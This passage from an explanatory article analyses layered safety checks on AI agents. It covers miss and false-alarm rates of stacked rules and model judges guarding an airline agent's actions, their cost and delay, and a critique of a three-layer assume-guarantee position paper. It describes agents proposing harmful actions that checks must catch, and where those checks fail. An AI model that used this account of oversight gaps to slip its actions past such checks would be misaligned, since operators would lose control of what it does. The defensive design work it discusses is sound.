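1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%

For an airline's agent that proposes 5,000 actions a day, 50 of them bad, and layers that each miss 10% of bad actions, the totals would be:

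| Independent layers | Bad actions let through per day | Good actions stopped per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 248 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 483 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 706 |

The third layer prevents about one more bad action every two days and stops 223 more good ones each day. If sorting out each wrongly stopped action costs $5, the third layer costs roughly $2,500 for each bad action it prevents. That could be worthwhile if a bad action might destroy a database, but not if it is a wrong cancellation that costs $200 to fix.

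Overlap between layers reduces the total number of false alarms. If all three layers wrongly stopped the same good actions, the combined false-alarm rate would stay at 5%. In Yang's study, the rules and the DeepSeek judge each wrongly stopped 17 of 246 good actions, including six that both stopped. Together they stopped 28, compared with about 33 if their errors had been independent. The ideal pair of layers would miss different bad actions but wrongly stop the same good ones, so an operator has to measure both kinds of overlap.

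Requiring two of the three layers to object would cut false alarms in the example from 14.3% to 0.7%. But it would raise the joint miss rate from 0.1% to 2.8%, and it would let two judges outvote a fixed rule. An airline might accept those drawbacks for seat changes, but any one layer should be able to stop an action the airline can't undo.

Extra judges also cause delays, because each verdict requires another model call. Three judges that each take two seconds would add six seconds to every action if they run one after another, or two seconds if they run at the same time. An agent that takes ten actions to serve a passenger would keep her waiting an extra 20 to 60 seconds. The harness could save some of this time by calling the judges only when the agent is about to change something, and not when it looks up bookings.

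The cost of extra judges grows in the same way. At one cent per verdict, three judges on 5,000 actions a day would cost $150 a day. Running the fixed checks first, as Wahi's software does, saves money because the airline doesn't pay for verdicts on actions the rules have already blocked. But most proposed actions are good and pass the rules, so the airline would still pay for nearly all the verdicts.

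### Whether agents need three layers with contracts

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single layer, however well built, can make an agent safe, because different safety questions need information that becomes available at different times. It is a position paper with no experiments.

The paper's main example is a robot that brings water to residents of a care home. Before the robot moves, a user layer checks whether its plan matches the caregiver's request and the home's rules. Once sensor data on the surroundings is available, an operational layer checks whether the robot is certified to work in those conditions, and blocks a visit to a room where a medical procedure is in progress. While the robot moves, a functional layer limits its speed and force.

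Each layer has a contract consisting of an assumption and a guarantee. If the assumption holds, the layer delivers its guarantee with at least a stated probability. The user layer guarantees that the plan visits only authorized rooms, for example, and the operational layer takes this as its assumption. The robot is safe only if all three guarantees hold, so

P(safe) = P(U) × P(O, given U) × P(F, given U and O)

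where U, O and F mean that the user, operational and functional guarantees hold.

These layers protect against different dangers, unlike a rule and a judge that both look for the same bad action, so the robot is safe only when every layer succeeds. If the layers are independent, their success rates multiply, and each added requirement lowers the total. With the paper's illustrative rates of 95%, 90% and 92%, the robot would be safe 78.7% of the time, which is lower than any single layer's rate. The robot also can't be safe more often than its weakest layer succeeds. If the operational layer succeeds only 75% of the time, the total can't exceed 75%, even if the other two layers are perfect.

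Bensalem and colleagues derive several estimates of overall safety that don't require independence. The simplest subtracts the sum of the three failure rates from 100%, which gives a guaranteed minimum of 77.0%. This minimum is useful because it holds however the failures overlap.

Another of the paper's supposed minimums is actually a maximum. The formula adds back the probability that each pair of layers fails together, but it doesn't subtract the probability that all three fail. If all three layers always failed together, 10% of the time, the formula would give 100% safety when the true figure is 90%. In the paper's own example, this "minimum" is 83.0%, but an exact calculation gives 82.6%. A second exact calculation gives 85.7% for the same robot, so the illustrative numbers can't all describe one system. None of this affects the case for having layers, but these figures are unsuitable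 for certification.

The claim that an agent needs exactly three layers is also weaker than it sounds. According to the proof, any design with fewer stages must either leave one of the three questions unanswered or contain the three stages without naming them. A single program that ran all three checks at the right times would therefore count as three layers. The paper argues that hidden boundaries make such a program harder to audit. That is a reasonable point about good design, but it doesn't prove that a simpler structure is impossible.

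The three stages also fit a robot better than an airline's agent. The functional layer controls continuous movement, but `cancel_reservation` has no speed or force to limit. The user layer is supposed to check a plan against policy before the system has observed anything. But the airline can't tell whether a cancellation follows its policy until it has looked up the booking, so the checks on policy and on current conditions largely merge.

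The point about timing does apply here. Suppose a check approves a cancellation at 13:55, the flight leaves at 14:00, and the agent sends the cancellation at 14:05. The approval was correct at 13:55, but the airline cancelled the trip after the flight had left. A better check at 13:55 wouldn't have helped, because the flight hadn't left yet. The airline has to check the flight's status again when the cancellation runs.

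Contracts are also useful for recording what each layer depends on. A contract for the flown-flight check would state that the check assumes the flight database is current, and someone would then have to ensure that it is. The probabilities are much harder to supply. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that standard statistical methods don't directly apply, because each step of an agent's run depends on earlier ones. They also acknowledge that a new model requires fresh estimates, and warn that several layers built on one model may fail together. Their contracts cover only safety, not whether the agent gets its work done.
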